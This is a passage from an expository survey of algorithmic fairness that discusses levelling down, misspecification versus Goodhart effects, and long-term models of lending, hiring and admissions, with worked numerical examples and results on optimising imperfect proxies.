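Their alternative is "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints. The designer sets a floor that every group must reach and leaves groups above it alone. In the hospital example, a floor of 80% for the true positive rate would leave group B as it was and require a lower threshold for group A, which would find 20 more cases there. If group A's curve runs straight from its current point to the top corner, the lower threshold would also raise the false positive rate from 20% to 60%, so the hospital would flag 540 healthy people instead of 180. That may be worthwhile if a flag leads to a scan, and very harmful if it leads to a treatment with severe side effects. A floor prevents the pointless loss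 to group B, but making the model better at recognising disease in group A requires better data or better tests.

### A Goodhart effect, or a bad criterion?

Weerts and colleagues present all these failures as examples of Goodhart's law. Most fit misspecification better, since the mismatch exists before anyone optimises. In the disease example where the groups have different risks, the perfect model violates demographic parity, so parity is the wrong requirement by its definition alone. The cost label was also mismatched from the start. Black patients had lower bills than white patients with the same illnesses whether or not an algorithm was predicting them, and a more accurate forecast of bills would reproduce that difference more closely.

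Randomised thresholds come closer to a Goodhart effect. A small gap in error rates may no longer show that developers took care once they can produce it with a lottery, much as the banks closed their gap by lending at random. This would be the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

The argument holds only if small gaps were a good sign before models were adjusted to shrink them, and Weerts and colleagues offer no data on that. Some unadjusted models may have small gaps because they are equally bad for everyone. Zietlow and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. None of the methods they examined checked error rates on data held back from training, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think the models probably just deteriorated. Weerts and colleagues also don't compare fairness measures with other targets, such as profit or exam results, so they have not shown that fairness measures are *particularly*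 sensitive.

Both explanations may be partly right about levelling down. Equally good service and equally bad service both satisfy equalized odds, which is a flaw in the specification. Optimisation then led to equally bad service because that was the most accurate way to comply. A floor on each group's true positive rate removes that option, which suggests that much of the damage came from the specification. If developers met the floor by flagging nearly everyone, the new criterion would have a similar flaw.

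### A flawed measure or none

A defender of the criteria can answer that every measure of fairness is flawed and that the alternative may be worse. Jacobs and Wallach want people to keep measuring contested things, but to state which understanding they have in mind and test it. Mittelstadt and colleagues still regard unequal rates as a useful warning. Obermeyer and colleagues used a fairness criterion to find the fault in the hospital's algorithm, by checking whether black and white patients with equal scores were equally healthy.

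The study also suggests that professional judgement is a weak substitute for a better measure, even an imperfect one. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were black. Random enrolment within each level of the score would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the algorithm's error. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%.

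This reply justifies measuring a fairness criterion better than it justifies enforcing one. In the randomised example, group B's patients would have been better off without the constraint, and group A's would have been no worse off. The reply also assumes that people keep checking. Jacobs and Wallach fear that institutions will adopt a system without further scrutiny once someone has certified it as fair, and the cost algorithm would have passed a calibration test against its own label. Schwöbel and Remmers propose that designers write down the ethical goal, the formula meant to express it and the later effects they expect. A designer who did this for the disease model would have had to forecast how many people in group A would fall ill, and could have seen the problem with parity before anyone was treated.

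## Whether the harm persists when decisions repeat

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending, but people apply for loans more than once. A borrower who defaults has a lower score when she next applies. If the bank has to keep lending to her group at the same rate, it may lend to her again when she is even less likely to repay, and the harm grows. If the bank turns her away, the harm may stop there. People may also change their behaviour. They might start saving for a deposit if they see that loans are within reach, or not bother if they think approval is certain.

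*Long-term fairness* is the study of fairness when current decisions change future applicants. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes its aim as achieving and maintaining fairness over time rather than in isolated decisions. Economists studied the same problem decades earlier, when they asked whether affirmative action could ever make itself unnecessary.

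### A quota that leaves the stereotype intact

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model two groups of workers with the same abilities and training costs. Employers offer an ordinary job that anyone can do and a skilled job that only trained workers do well. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer, who can't see whether they have trained. The employer sees each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, and interprets that result based on how many people in the group it believes have trained.

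These beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers think few members of group A have trained, they demand a better test result from group A. Training may then improve their chances less, so fewer members of group A train, and the employers turn out to be right. A single employer cannot break the pattern, because workers don't know which employer they will meet.

The following numbers fit a special case of Coate and Loury's model. Trained workers have a 70% chance of passing the test and a 30% chance of an unclear result. Untrained workers have an 80% chance of failing and a 20% chance of an unclear result. An employer gains 2 units by giving the skilled job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one, so it wants at least a 60% chance that the worker has trained. When a worker's result is unclear, the chance that she has trained is at least 60% only if at least half of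 her group has trained. The skilled job is worth 0.7 to every worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose employers give skilled jobs to members of group B whose results are unclear, but not to members of group A whose results are unclear. Every trained member of group B then gets a skilled job, and so do 20% of the untrained ones. Training raises their chances by 80 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the 56% of group B whose costs are below 0.56 will train. In group A, training raises a worker's chances from zero to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% will train. Since 56% is above one half and 49% is below it, employers have no reason to change either policy.

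Now suppose that group A is 5% of workers, and the government requires employers to give skilled jobs to both groups at the same rate. The cheapest way to comply is to keep group B's rate the same and raise group A's to match. To do this, employers have to accept everyone in group A with an unclear result and some who fail. Untrained members of group A now have a reasonable chance of a skilled job, which makes training less worthwhile. The share of group A who train falls from 49% to 48% in the next round and eventually settles at 44%.

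| | Group B | Group A before the quota | Group A under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Chance of a skilled job if trained | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of a skilled job if untrained | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Share with a skilled job | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Group A has almost twice as many skilled jobs as before, but employers now have better evidence that its members are less qualified. Fewer than half the group has trained, so if the government lifts the quota, employers will again reject members with unclear results and the group will lose its gains.

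The quota also has an equilibrium in which 56% of each group trains. It is unstable, because if group A's share falls slightly below 56%, employers begin to accept people who failed the test, and the share falls further.

Coate and Loury prove that a quota will eliminate the stereotype if raising the standard for a group always reduces the share of its members who get skilled jobs. That condition can fail because a higher standard may induce more people to train, and the extra trained workers may outnumber those the standard excludes. As a rough guide, the quota will work if the test reveals little about whether someone has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive to train is strongest. Neither is true in the example, where the average cost of training is 0.5 and the greatest benefit is 0.56. They also prove that patronising equilibria can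 arise without the example's special test, when test scores vary smoothly and the disadvantaged group is small enough.

Getting rid of the stereotype is not always an improvement. Coate and Loury point out that employers might come to think as poorly of group B as they do of group A, which could leave both groups worse off.

A quota can also widen a skills gap that stereotypes did not cause. Suppose group A has worse schools, so training is harder for its members. Modest pressure to narrow the gap in jobs makes employers lower their standard for group A. This discourages training and widens the skills gap if the standard was already lenient, but encourages training and narrows the gap if the standard was so strict that few people thought training worthwhile. Coate and Loury suggest that a government could narrow the gap more reliably by rewarding workers directly for getting skilled jobs,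 since this makes training more valuable without making it less necessary.

Hu and Chen reached a more hopeful conclusion about demographic parity, partly because firms in their labour market model can see workers' investment in education and can require some from everyone they hire. Employers in Coate and Loury's model can't see training, so they comply by hiring people who may have none.

### Repeated lending in a simulator

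*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) uses simulations to study bank lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention, such as deciding where to send inspectors. The lending simulation extends Liu and colleagues' model to many rounds. Repayment still raises a borrower's score and default still lowers it, but borrowers may now apply again later (Srinivasan, 2020, in *ML-fairness-gym*, Google's account of the simulation software).

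The simulation compares two banks over 100 steps. Both set score thresholds to maximise profit, but one must also satisfy equal opportunity at every step. The constrained bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group and lent to more people who defaulted. The one-step harm persisted, and the gap between the groups' average scores ended up wider than under the unconstrained bank.

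The constrained bank also made far more loans to the disadvantaged group. Srinivasan remarks that one could call this bank better or worse for the group, depending on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or total loans. Neither measure is quite right. A borrower who repays a car loan has a car and a better score, while one who defaults may lose both, but the total number of loans counts them equally.

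The constrained bank also did not achieve equal opportunity over the whole simulation, although it met the criterion at every step. Suppose that in the first year 80 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and the bank approves half of each. By the second year, defaults have damaged group A's credit, so only 20 of its applicants would repay, compared with 60 in group B. The bank approves 80% of each. Over both years, it has approved 56 of the 100 applicants in group A who would repay, and 68 of the 100 in group B. The true positive rates are equal within each year, but most of group A's applicants who would repay applied in the first year, when the bank approved a smaller share. Srinivasan identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subset of the data disappears in the combined data.

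A regulator therefore has to decide over what period the rates should be equal. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, discuss the same choice for systems that recommend videos or products. They prefer to include fairness in an objective that covers a whole period, because user feedback can recreate a disparity that was corrected at one moment.

### Applicants who leave

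In the lending simulation, people keep applying however badly the bank treats them. Xueru Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention When Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, let people leave. Their state variable, the quantity they track from round to round, is the number of people in each group who still use the system. The update rule is

next round's members = current members × share who stay + newcomers

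The share who stay depends on how the system treats the group, for instance on how often it makes mistakes about its members.

A moderate difference in accuracy between groups can grow over repeated decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose each group gains 100 newcomers per round, and 10% of group B and 20% of group A leave. Membership settles when departures equal arrivals, at 1,000 for group B and 500 for group A. A system trained to minimise its average error then gives group B twice as much weight. If no single decision rule suits both groups, training will favour a rule that suits group B, and mistakes about group A will increase. If 25% of group A then leaves each round, it settles at 400 members and has even less influence on training.

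Whether a fairness constraint stops this process depends on why people leave. If they leave because of mistakes of any kind, equalising the groups' overall error rates makes them leave at the same rate, and the groups end up the same size. Equal opportunity may not help, because it ignores false positives. If people leave because the system rejected them, equal selection rates are the better choice. Zhang and colleagues show that under common fairness criteria the imbalance can keep growing until one group nearly disappears from the data. They recommend choosing the criterion only after working out what drives people away.

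It may be hard to establish whether the harm persists when decisions repeat. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate loan applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. If people react to how their peers are treated, a lender could have equal error rates this year and still lose applicants because of last year's decisions.

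*Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) examines the hypothesis that slightly favouring an under-represented group in selection leads more people from that group to apply later. In its model, several institutions choose from the same pool, so one institution's choices can affect who applies to the others.

### Whether acceptance helps or discourages

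In a second paper, *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang and colleagues keep the size of each group fixed and track the share of its members who are qualified. Call that share q. A qualified person may lose her qualification by the next round, and an unqualified person may gain one. The chance of each change depends on whether the institution accepted her. The update rule is

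q′ = q × [TPR × a₁ + (1 − TPR) × a₀] + (1 − q) × [FPR × b₁ + (1 − FPR) × b₀]

TPR is the share of qualified people whom the institution accepts, and FPR is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. A qualified person stays qualified in the next round with probability a₁ if accepted and a₀ if refused. An unqualified person becomes qualified with probability b₁ if accepted and b₀ if refused.

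Acceptance may give people a "leg-up", as when a first job teaches skills, so that a₁ is above a₀ and b₁ is above b₀. It may instead cause a "lack of motivation", as when people with secure places stop working hard, which reverses both inequalities. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports that Zhang and colleagues concluded that constraints help only when the leg-up is the stronger effect. When lack of motivation dominates, they recommend combining a constraint with another measure that counters the lack of motivation.

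An example with fixed selection rates shows why. Suppose that when the institution refuses people in group B, 70% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified will be qualified in the next round. Acceptance raises each figure by 20 percentage points. Group A has worse schools, so each of its figures is 10 points lower. Without a constraint, the institution accepts 60% of group B and 30% of group A. Demographic parity raises group A's rate to 60%.

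Suppose acceptance subtracts 20 points instead of adding them, and group B's chances after a refusal are 90% and 50%. Group A's chances are again 10 points lower. The table shows the share of each group that is qualified once the shares stop changing.

| | Group B | Group A, unconstrained | Group A, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 70% | 43% | 53% |
| Acceptance discourages | 63% | 57% | 47% |

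Parity narrows the gap from 27 points to 17 when acceptance helps, and widens it from 7 points to 17 when acceptance discourages. In both cases, the 17-point gap comes from the difference in schools, which no selection rule in the example changes. A regulator who knew only the initial selection and qualification rates could not tell which case applied.

Zhang and colleagues warn that even when a fairness constraint could work, it may be hard to get right because the result is sensitive to the details of the problem. In reality, the institution also adjusts its thresholds as the groups change, and the same decision may help some people and discourage others.

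Hussein Mouzannar, Mesrob Ohannessian and Nathan Srebro (2019), in *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, also track the qualified share of each group. In their model, that share changes depending on how often an institution selects the group's qualified and unqualified members. They prove that imposing demographic parity can prevent groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without any constraint.

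In a small example using Coate and Loury's assumption about incentives, a college can see exactly who is qualified, and each generation decides afresh whether to prepare. If the college admits every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones, 75% of any group will prepare. If it also admits some unqualified members of a group, preparing makes less difference to whether its members get in, and the share who prepare falls to 75% × (1 − FPR), where FPR is the share of the group's unqualified applicants who are admitted.

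Suppose past discrimination has left 40% of group A qualified, compared with 75% of group B. Without a constraint, the college admits exactly the qualified applicants, and 75% of group A's next generation prepares, so the gap closes in one generation. Now suppose the college must admit 75% of each group, and group A is so small that the college does not consider lowering group B's rate. Of every 100 applicants from group A, it admits the 40 who are qualified and 35 of the 60 who are not. The false positive rate is 58%, so only 31% of group A's next generation prepares. The college must then admit even more unqualified applicants to reach 75%, and the qualified share falls to 27% and settles at 25%.

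Demographic parity was unnecessary for this college because it had perfect information. Mouzannar and colleagues think that real unconstrained policies do not lead to equality. In such cases, parity can make the groups equal but leave both less qualified than before. They also identify conditions under which parity makes the groups equal and improves both. Even the institution may benefit, since it can gain more from a better-qualified population than from being free to select as it likes.

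### When decisions remove the conflict between criteria

The criteria conflict because base rates differ between groups, but a lender's decisions may change those rates over several rounds. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Seamus Somerstep, Ya'acov Ritov and Yuekai Sun (2024) use this to find policies that satisfy otherwise incompatible criteria. "Performative" refers to performative prediction, in which using a model's predictions changes the data the model is later applied to.

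Chouldechova's equation, which links a group's false positive rate to its base rate, shows why this is possible. Suppose the lender wants a true positive rate of 80% and a repayment rate of 80% among approved applicants in each group. If 40% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the false positive rates must be 13.3% and 30%. If the lender's policy eventually brings both base rates to 50%, both false positive rates are 20%. The lender can then satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together, and the selection rates are also equal.

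The theorems about incompatible criteria remain true because they concern a population with fixed and unequal base rates. Somerstep and colleagues' result depends on a policymaker who can predict how people will respond and steer them. The policymaker also has to choose which criteria to violate in the meantime. Enforcing a criterion in each round may not have the same effect. In Coate and Loury's example, the quota moves the two groups' shares of trained workers further apart, from 49% and 56% to 44% and 56%, which worsens the conflict between the criteria.

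### Gaps that arise by chance

The groups discussed so far differed at the start in their past treatment, their resources or employers' beliefs about them. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a gap can arise between groups that are identical in every way. They consider two groups of equal size and a college with places for a fixed share of the population, less than half. Each person is either a "high type", who is likely to succeed in life, or a "low type". The state variable is the share of high types in each group.

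The college admits high types first and fills any remaining places with low types. When it can't admit everyone of one type, it admits the same share of that type from each group. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that fills every place, puts merit first and satisfies equalized odds. The college therefore meets a demanding fairness criterion in every generation, even if a long-run gap arises.

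In their basic model, anyone who attends college becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A rejected high type remains one with a much smaller probability, and a rejected low type stays a low type. Suppose the college has places for 30% of the population and p is 0.9. On average, the share of high types in each group moves towards 0.9 × 30% = 27%, wherever it starts.

Convergence can be slow. Suppose 10% of group A and 40% of group B are high types, enough to fill five-sixths of the college's places. The college gives the remaining places to low types, and group A gets 60% of them because it has more low types. After one generation the high-type shares are 14.4% and 39.6%, so the gap has fallen from 30 points to about 25. At this pace it takes about a dozen generations to fall below 5 points, or about 300 years if a generation is 25 years, even though selection satisfies equalized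 odds throughout. A more effective college makes the gap last longer, because success then depends more on who was admitted in the previous generation.

New gaps also keep arising by chance, even between groups that start out equal. This hardly matters for large populations, but it can matter for promotions in a small firm or for a fellowship with few places. In simulations where 10% of the population could be selected and each group had about ten people, nearly all the high types sometimes belonged to one group. These gaps later closed and others opened.

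Pokharel and colleagues then add one asymmetry. Members of whichever group has more high types get a small extra chance, ε, of being high types even if the college rejects them. For example, friends in good jobs might recommend them to employers. With this advantage, a gap that arises by chance becomes permanent. If ε is 3 percentage points in the example above, the equations give long-run shares of about 35% and 20%. If ε is at least 15 points, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

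A more detailed simulation, in which ability varies continuously and children partly inherit the benefits of their parents' education, gave similar results. With 500 people in each group, a small advantage gave the leading group about 60% of the places on average, and a larger one often gave it more than 70%. Adding more places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Pokharel and colleagues do not test demographic parity, a stronger criterion that would give each group half the places, so the simulation does not show that it would fail too.

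### When the fairer rule costs the lender less

A fairness constraint usually costs a lender money on the data it has when choosing a rule. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether that cost remains after the rule has changed the applicant population. Their lender chooses from a set of rules that each give a different weight to fairness. They apply each rule to the population once, then evaluate it on the population that results. A rule is a poor choice if another rule does at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one of them.

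The bank in the five-band illustration gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It would refuse an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying, because it expects to lose 0.1 on her. If it lends to her anyway and she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 85%, and the bank can expect to earn 0.25 on that loan. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth 0.78 × 0.25 = 0.195 in the next round. If the bank refuses her the first time, she returns with the same score and it refuses her again.

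Valdrighi and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. If fairness means reducing the costs of whichever group is worse off, which they call Rawlsian fairness after John Rawls, giving it more weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Some weight on fairness is then better than none if accepting a break-even applicant from the disadvantaged group makes her, on average, less costly to the lender afterwards than refusing her would. A rule that aims only to close the gap between the groups, as demographic parity does, may also refuse more of the advantaged group. For such a rule, the theorem requires that the lender gain more from one group than it loses from the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

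They tested this with the American credit scores from 2003, using 500,000 simulated applicants, of whom 12% were black and 88% white. The lender gained 1 unit on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. A repayment raised the applicant's score by 75 points, a default lowered it by 150 and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian rule, the lender did better later if it lowered the threshold for black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and kept the threshold for white applicants at about 600. Under the rule that only closed the gap, the threshold for white applicants rose to about 700 at one setting. The later losses on white applicants outweighed the gains, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

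The Rawlsian case for lowering the threshold for black applicants became stronger as repayment raised borrowers' scores by more. The lender's best choice was to lower that threshold to about 620 when repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, and to about 550 when it raised them by 150 points.

The comparison counts the lender's results only after the population has changed, so it leaves out what the lender lost on the first round of loans. That loss is small for applicants just below break-even, but it grows as the threshold falls. The simulations also define fairness as fewer refusals rather than higher scores. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a slightly lower threshold can reduce refusals without lowering scores. This lender breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment, while borrowers gain on average from a loan if their chance is above 67%. If the lender lowers its threshold below 67%, it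 will still make loans that hurt borrowers on average.

Judging a lender by its accuracy can make harm look like progress. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which default lowers scores and nothing raises them. As the weight on fairness increased, more black applicants got loans and defaulted, and fewer black applicants were creditworthy afterwards. The lender's predictions became more accurate because it could now correctly refuse people who, before their first loan damaged their credit, would have repaid. A regulator who looked only at accuracy and refusals would have seen both improve. A lender judged on profit gained nothing from these defaults.

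### What decides the outcome

Fairness constraints tend to help when acceptance leaves people better prepared and institutions cannot comply by accepting people who have not prepared. They tend to do harm when loans lead to default, or when easier acceptance discourages preparation. As with a single round of decisions, the danger is greater when the protected group is small.

The results of Coate and Loury, Mouzannar and colleagues, and Somerstep and colleagues are theorems. D'Amour and colleagues' lending results come from simulations. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues prove theorems and illustrate them numerically, while Pokharel and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues combine proofs with simulations. Valdrighi and colleagues start from real credit scores but assume how scores change after a decision. None of these studies measured delayed impact by following real applicants after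 an institution adopted a fairness constraint.

| Model | What refusal does | Do people invest in response? | Did the constraint help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coate and Loury | Leaves the worker in an ordinary job | Yes, before applying | More skilled jobs for group A, but the skills gap may remain or widen |
| Hu and Chen, labour market | Shuts the worker out of skilled jobs for good | Yes, and firms can see it | Yes, the gap closes |
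| D'Amour and colleagues, lending | Leaves the credit score unchanged | No | More loans, but a wider gap in scores |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | May make people leave | No, they stay or leave | Only if it equalises whatever makes people leave |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Raises or lowers the chance of being qualified later | Indirectly, through those chances | Yes if acceptance helps people, no if it discourages them |
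| Mouzannar and colleagues | Changes the group's later qualifications | Indirectly, through the update rule | Sometimes; it can also prevent equality or leave both groups less qualified |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Changes who later qualifies | Yes | Yes, if the policymaker can steer base rates together |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Lowers the chance of later success | No | Equalized odds held throughout, but a small group advantage made gaps permanent |
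| Valdrighi and colleagues | Leaves the score unchanged or lowers it | No | Often, if it did not raise the other group's threshold |

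## Whether fairness scores stay informative once they are optimised

Most of the harms described so far come from misspecification, meaning flaws that were in the criterion before anyone enforced it. One can test whether fairness scores are also subject to Goodhart effects by varying the pressure to improve the score and observing what happens to the goal.

### Turning up the penalty

We can do this for a lender using the penalised objective of Liu and colleagues, in which the bank maximises its profit minus λ times the gap in selection rates. A higher λ puts the bank under more pressure to close the gap. The figures below come from applying this objective to the five-band lending illustration, with group A at 18% of applicants. They are simple arithmetic on invented data, not results from Liu and colleagues.

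Profit is measured per applicant, in units of the bank's gain on a repaid loan. With no penalty, the bank lends to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. It would lose 0.25 on each loan to the next fifth of group A. Since group A is 18% of applicants, closing the gap with these loans costs 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045 for each unit of gap, so the bank makes them once λ exceeds 0.045. Each loan to the following fifth would lose 1 unit, so the bank makes those once λ exceeds 0.18. Each loan to the fifth after that would lose 2 units, which raises the threshold to 0.36. Closing the gap by refusing people in group B would cost 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 for each unit of gap, so extra loans to group A are always cheaper.

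| Penalty λ | Loans to group A | Gap in selection rates | Mean score change, group A | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.045 | 20% | 60 points | +10.5 | 46.9 |
| 0.045 to 0.18 | 40% | 40 points | +14.25 | 46.0 |
| 0.18 to 0.36 | 60% | 20 points | +11.25 | 42.4 |
| Above 0.36 | 80% | None | −0.75 | 35.2 |

The gap narrows at every step, while group A's mean score change rises once and then falls twice. A regulator who saw only the gap would think the last row was best.

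This pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that if the unconstrained bank selects a smaller share of group A than of group B, a higher λ never lowers group A's selection rate. They also prove that when the penalty is proportional to the gap, the bank complies fully at some finite λ, which is 0.36 in this case. Because group A's outcome curve is concave, once a rising selection rate starts to lower the group's mean, increasing λ further cannot raise it again.

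Whether this counts as a Goodhart effect depends partly on which policies one has seen. Suppose banks lend to 80% of group B and to 0%, 20% or 40% of group A. Across these three policies, the correlation between a smaller gap and a better outcome for group A is 0.96. If the banks instead lend to 40%, 60% or 80% of group A, it is −0.94. Someone who had seen only the first three policies would have had good evidence that smaller gaps are better for group A. The reversal at higher lending rates is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

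Optimisation caused the harm in the sense that the bank lent to 80% of group A only because of the penalty. But the outcome curve does not change with λ, so the criterion was also misspecified. A regulator who knows only the lower part of the curve faces the same practical danger as in any Goodhart effect, because the early results of enforcement are encouraging.

The gap also doesn't show how the bank is closing it. If group A is 30% of applicants, the bank lends to 40% of group A once λ passes 0.075 and to 60% once λ passes 0.3. Lending to the next fifth of group A would cost 0.6, but refusing people in group B now costs only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. When λ passes 0.35, the bank closes the last 20 points by refusing a quarter of its borrowers in group B, who would have gained 52.5 points each on average. Each of these three steps improves the score by 20 points.

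### When a good proxy stops working

The lending illustration has only a few policies to choose from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a large set of options and ask what happens as someone selects more and more strictly by an imperfect measure. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They keep only the options with the highest values of M and check whether M and G are still correlated among those. If the correlation has fallen to about zero, further selection on M is useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If it has become negative, further selection is harmful, which they call a strong one.

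Which of these happens depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of ξ, and someone accepts every option with M above a threshold. The table shows how many times more likely an option with G = 1 is to be accepted than an option with G = 0. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

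| Bar for M | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 291 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a bad option has almost no chance of clearing a high bar, so raising the bar keeps favouring good options. With exponential errors, raising the bar reduces every option's chances in the same proportion, so the selected options stop improving but don't get worse. With power-law errors, huge errors are common enough that a very high bar mostly selects for them. Results on the goal improve at first, then decline, and end up no better on average than without selection.

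El-Mhamdi and Hoang also explain why the correlation becomes negative in the power-law case. When a power-law error exceeds some value x, the excess tends to be proportional to x, and for the errors in the table it is x/2. An option with a low G needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so if it does, it usually exceeds the threshold by a wider margin. Among options above the threshold, a higher score is therefore a sign of a lower G.

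A high correlation between the proxy M and the goal G gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. When the goal and the errors are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select safely down to about the best option in 50 billion. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail, and M remains an excellent guide when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

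These results assume that the errors are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which stricter selection makes the expected goal fall without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, so ordinary checks would not reveal a problem. But the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options, so these options make up most of the selection once it is strict enough.

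Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence in more detail. They also revise the terms, because M can lose its correlation with G while G continues to improve, which they call a benign Goodhart's law. They call the law weak if the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The earlier power-law example, in which G returned to its average, would therefore count as weak.

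If the goal and the errors are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the errors do, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the law is benign, whatever the covariance between them. The covariance only affects how fast the goal improves. Among options with M above a high bar m, the average value of G is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ))

For example, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, the average is 0.8m when the goal and errors are independent. If their covariance is 0.25, the average falls to 0.71m because more of a high score comes from error. If their covariance is −0.25, the average rises to m.

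The condition that the goal varies more than the errors helps to separate Goodhart effects from misspecification. If the errors vary much more than the goal and tend to be large where the goal is low, Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ) can be negative, and selecting on M then lowers G. This sum is the covariance between M and G across all the options, so when it is negative, the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal even before anyone selects on it. A simple check on unselected options would show this.

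In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, a strong Goodhart's law, the goal is never negative and large errors occur mainly where it is close to zero. The errors are heavy-tailed, with a shape parameter b that is higher when the tail is lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1, the average goal among options that clear a high threshold m is approximately 1/m^(b−1). With a threshold of 10, that is 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse because a large error is then an even surer sign that the goal is near zero. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. Predicting what optimisation will do therefore requires knowing where the large errors occur as well as how heavy the tail is.

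Neither paper is about fairness criteria, and the limits they study fit a fairness gap poorly, because a gap can't be smaller than zero and so nobody can select for ever more extreme values of it. The finding about dependence is more relevant. In the lending illustration, the policy with the best score has the worst outcome for group A, so the proxy's errors are concentrated where they do the most damage. To apply the theorems properly, a regulator would need to know how a fairness score's errors are distributed across the rules that lenders might adopt.

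### Gaps that close only in the training data

So far the bank has known its selection rates exactly. In practice, a developer measures a fairness gap on a sample of people, so the measurement is noisy. Optimising for a small measured gap therefore selects partly for luck, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Suppose a lender's data include 100 people in group A and 1,000 in group B who would repay. A model's true positive rates are 75% in group A and 80% in group B, so the true gap is 5 points. The gap measured in this sample has a standard error of about 4.5 points, mostly because group A is small, and there is a little under a 10% chance that it is below 1 point. If the lender tries 20 models with the same true rates and their measured gaps are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will have a measured gap below 1 point. The lender can choose that model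 in good faith and still have a gap of 5 points when it makes real loans. Models tested on the same people will have correlated errors, so the chance would be lower in practice, but training a flexible model involves searching through far more than 20 possibilities.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, study this problem for constraints such as the four-fifths rule. A classifier that just meets the rule on its training data will probably violate it slightly on new data from the same population. More complex models can fit the quirks of the sample more easily.

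Cotter and colleagues' remedy is to give the two players in Agarwal and colleagues' game separate data. The player who chooses the model fits it to a training set, and the player who sets the penalties checks the constraints on a validation set, so the model cannot satisfy the constraints by memorising the people on whom they are checked. For two versions of this method, Cotter and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the violations on validation data and on new data. The limit depends mainly on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, and does not depend on the model's complexity.

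They also tested a simpler version without these guarantees. On simulated data designed to encourage overfitting, they required classifiers to find at least 97% of the positive cases. Over ten random splits of the data, separating the two players' data brought the classifiers closer to this target on new cases but made them slightly less accurate. The improvement was greatest for the most complex models, neural networks with 100 hidden units, and smallest for linear models.

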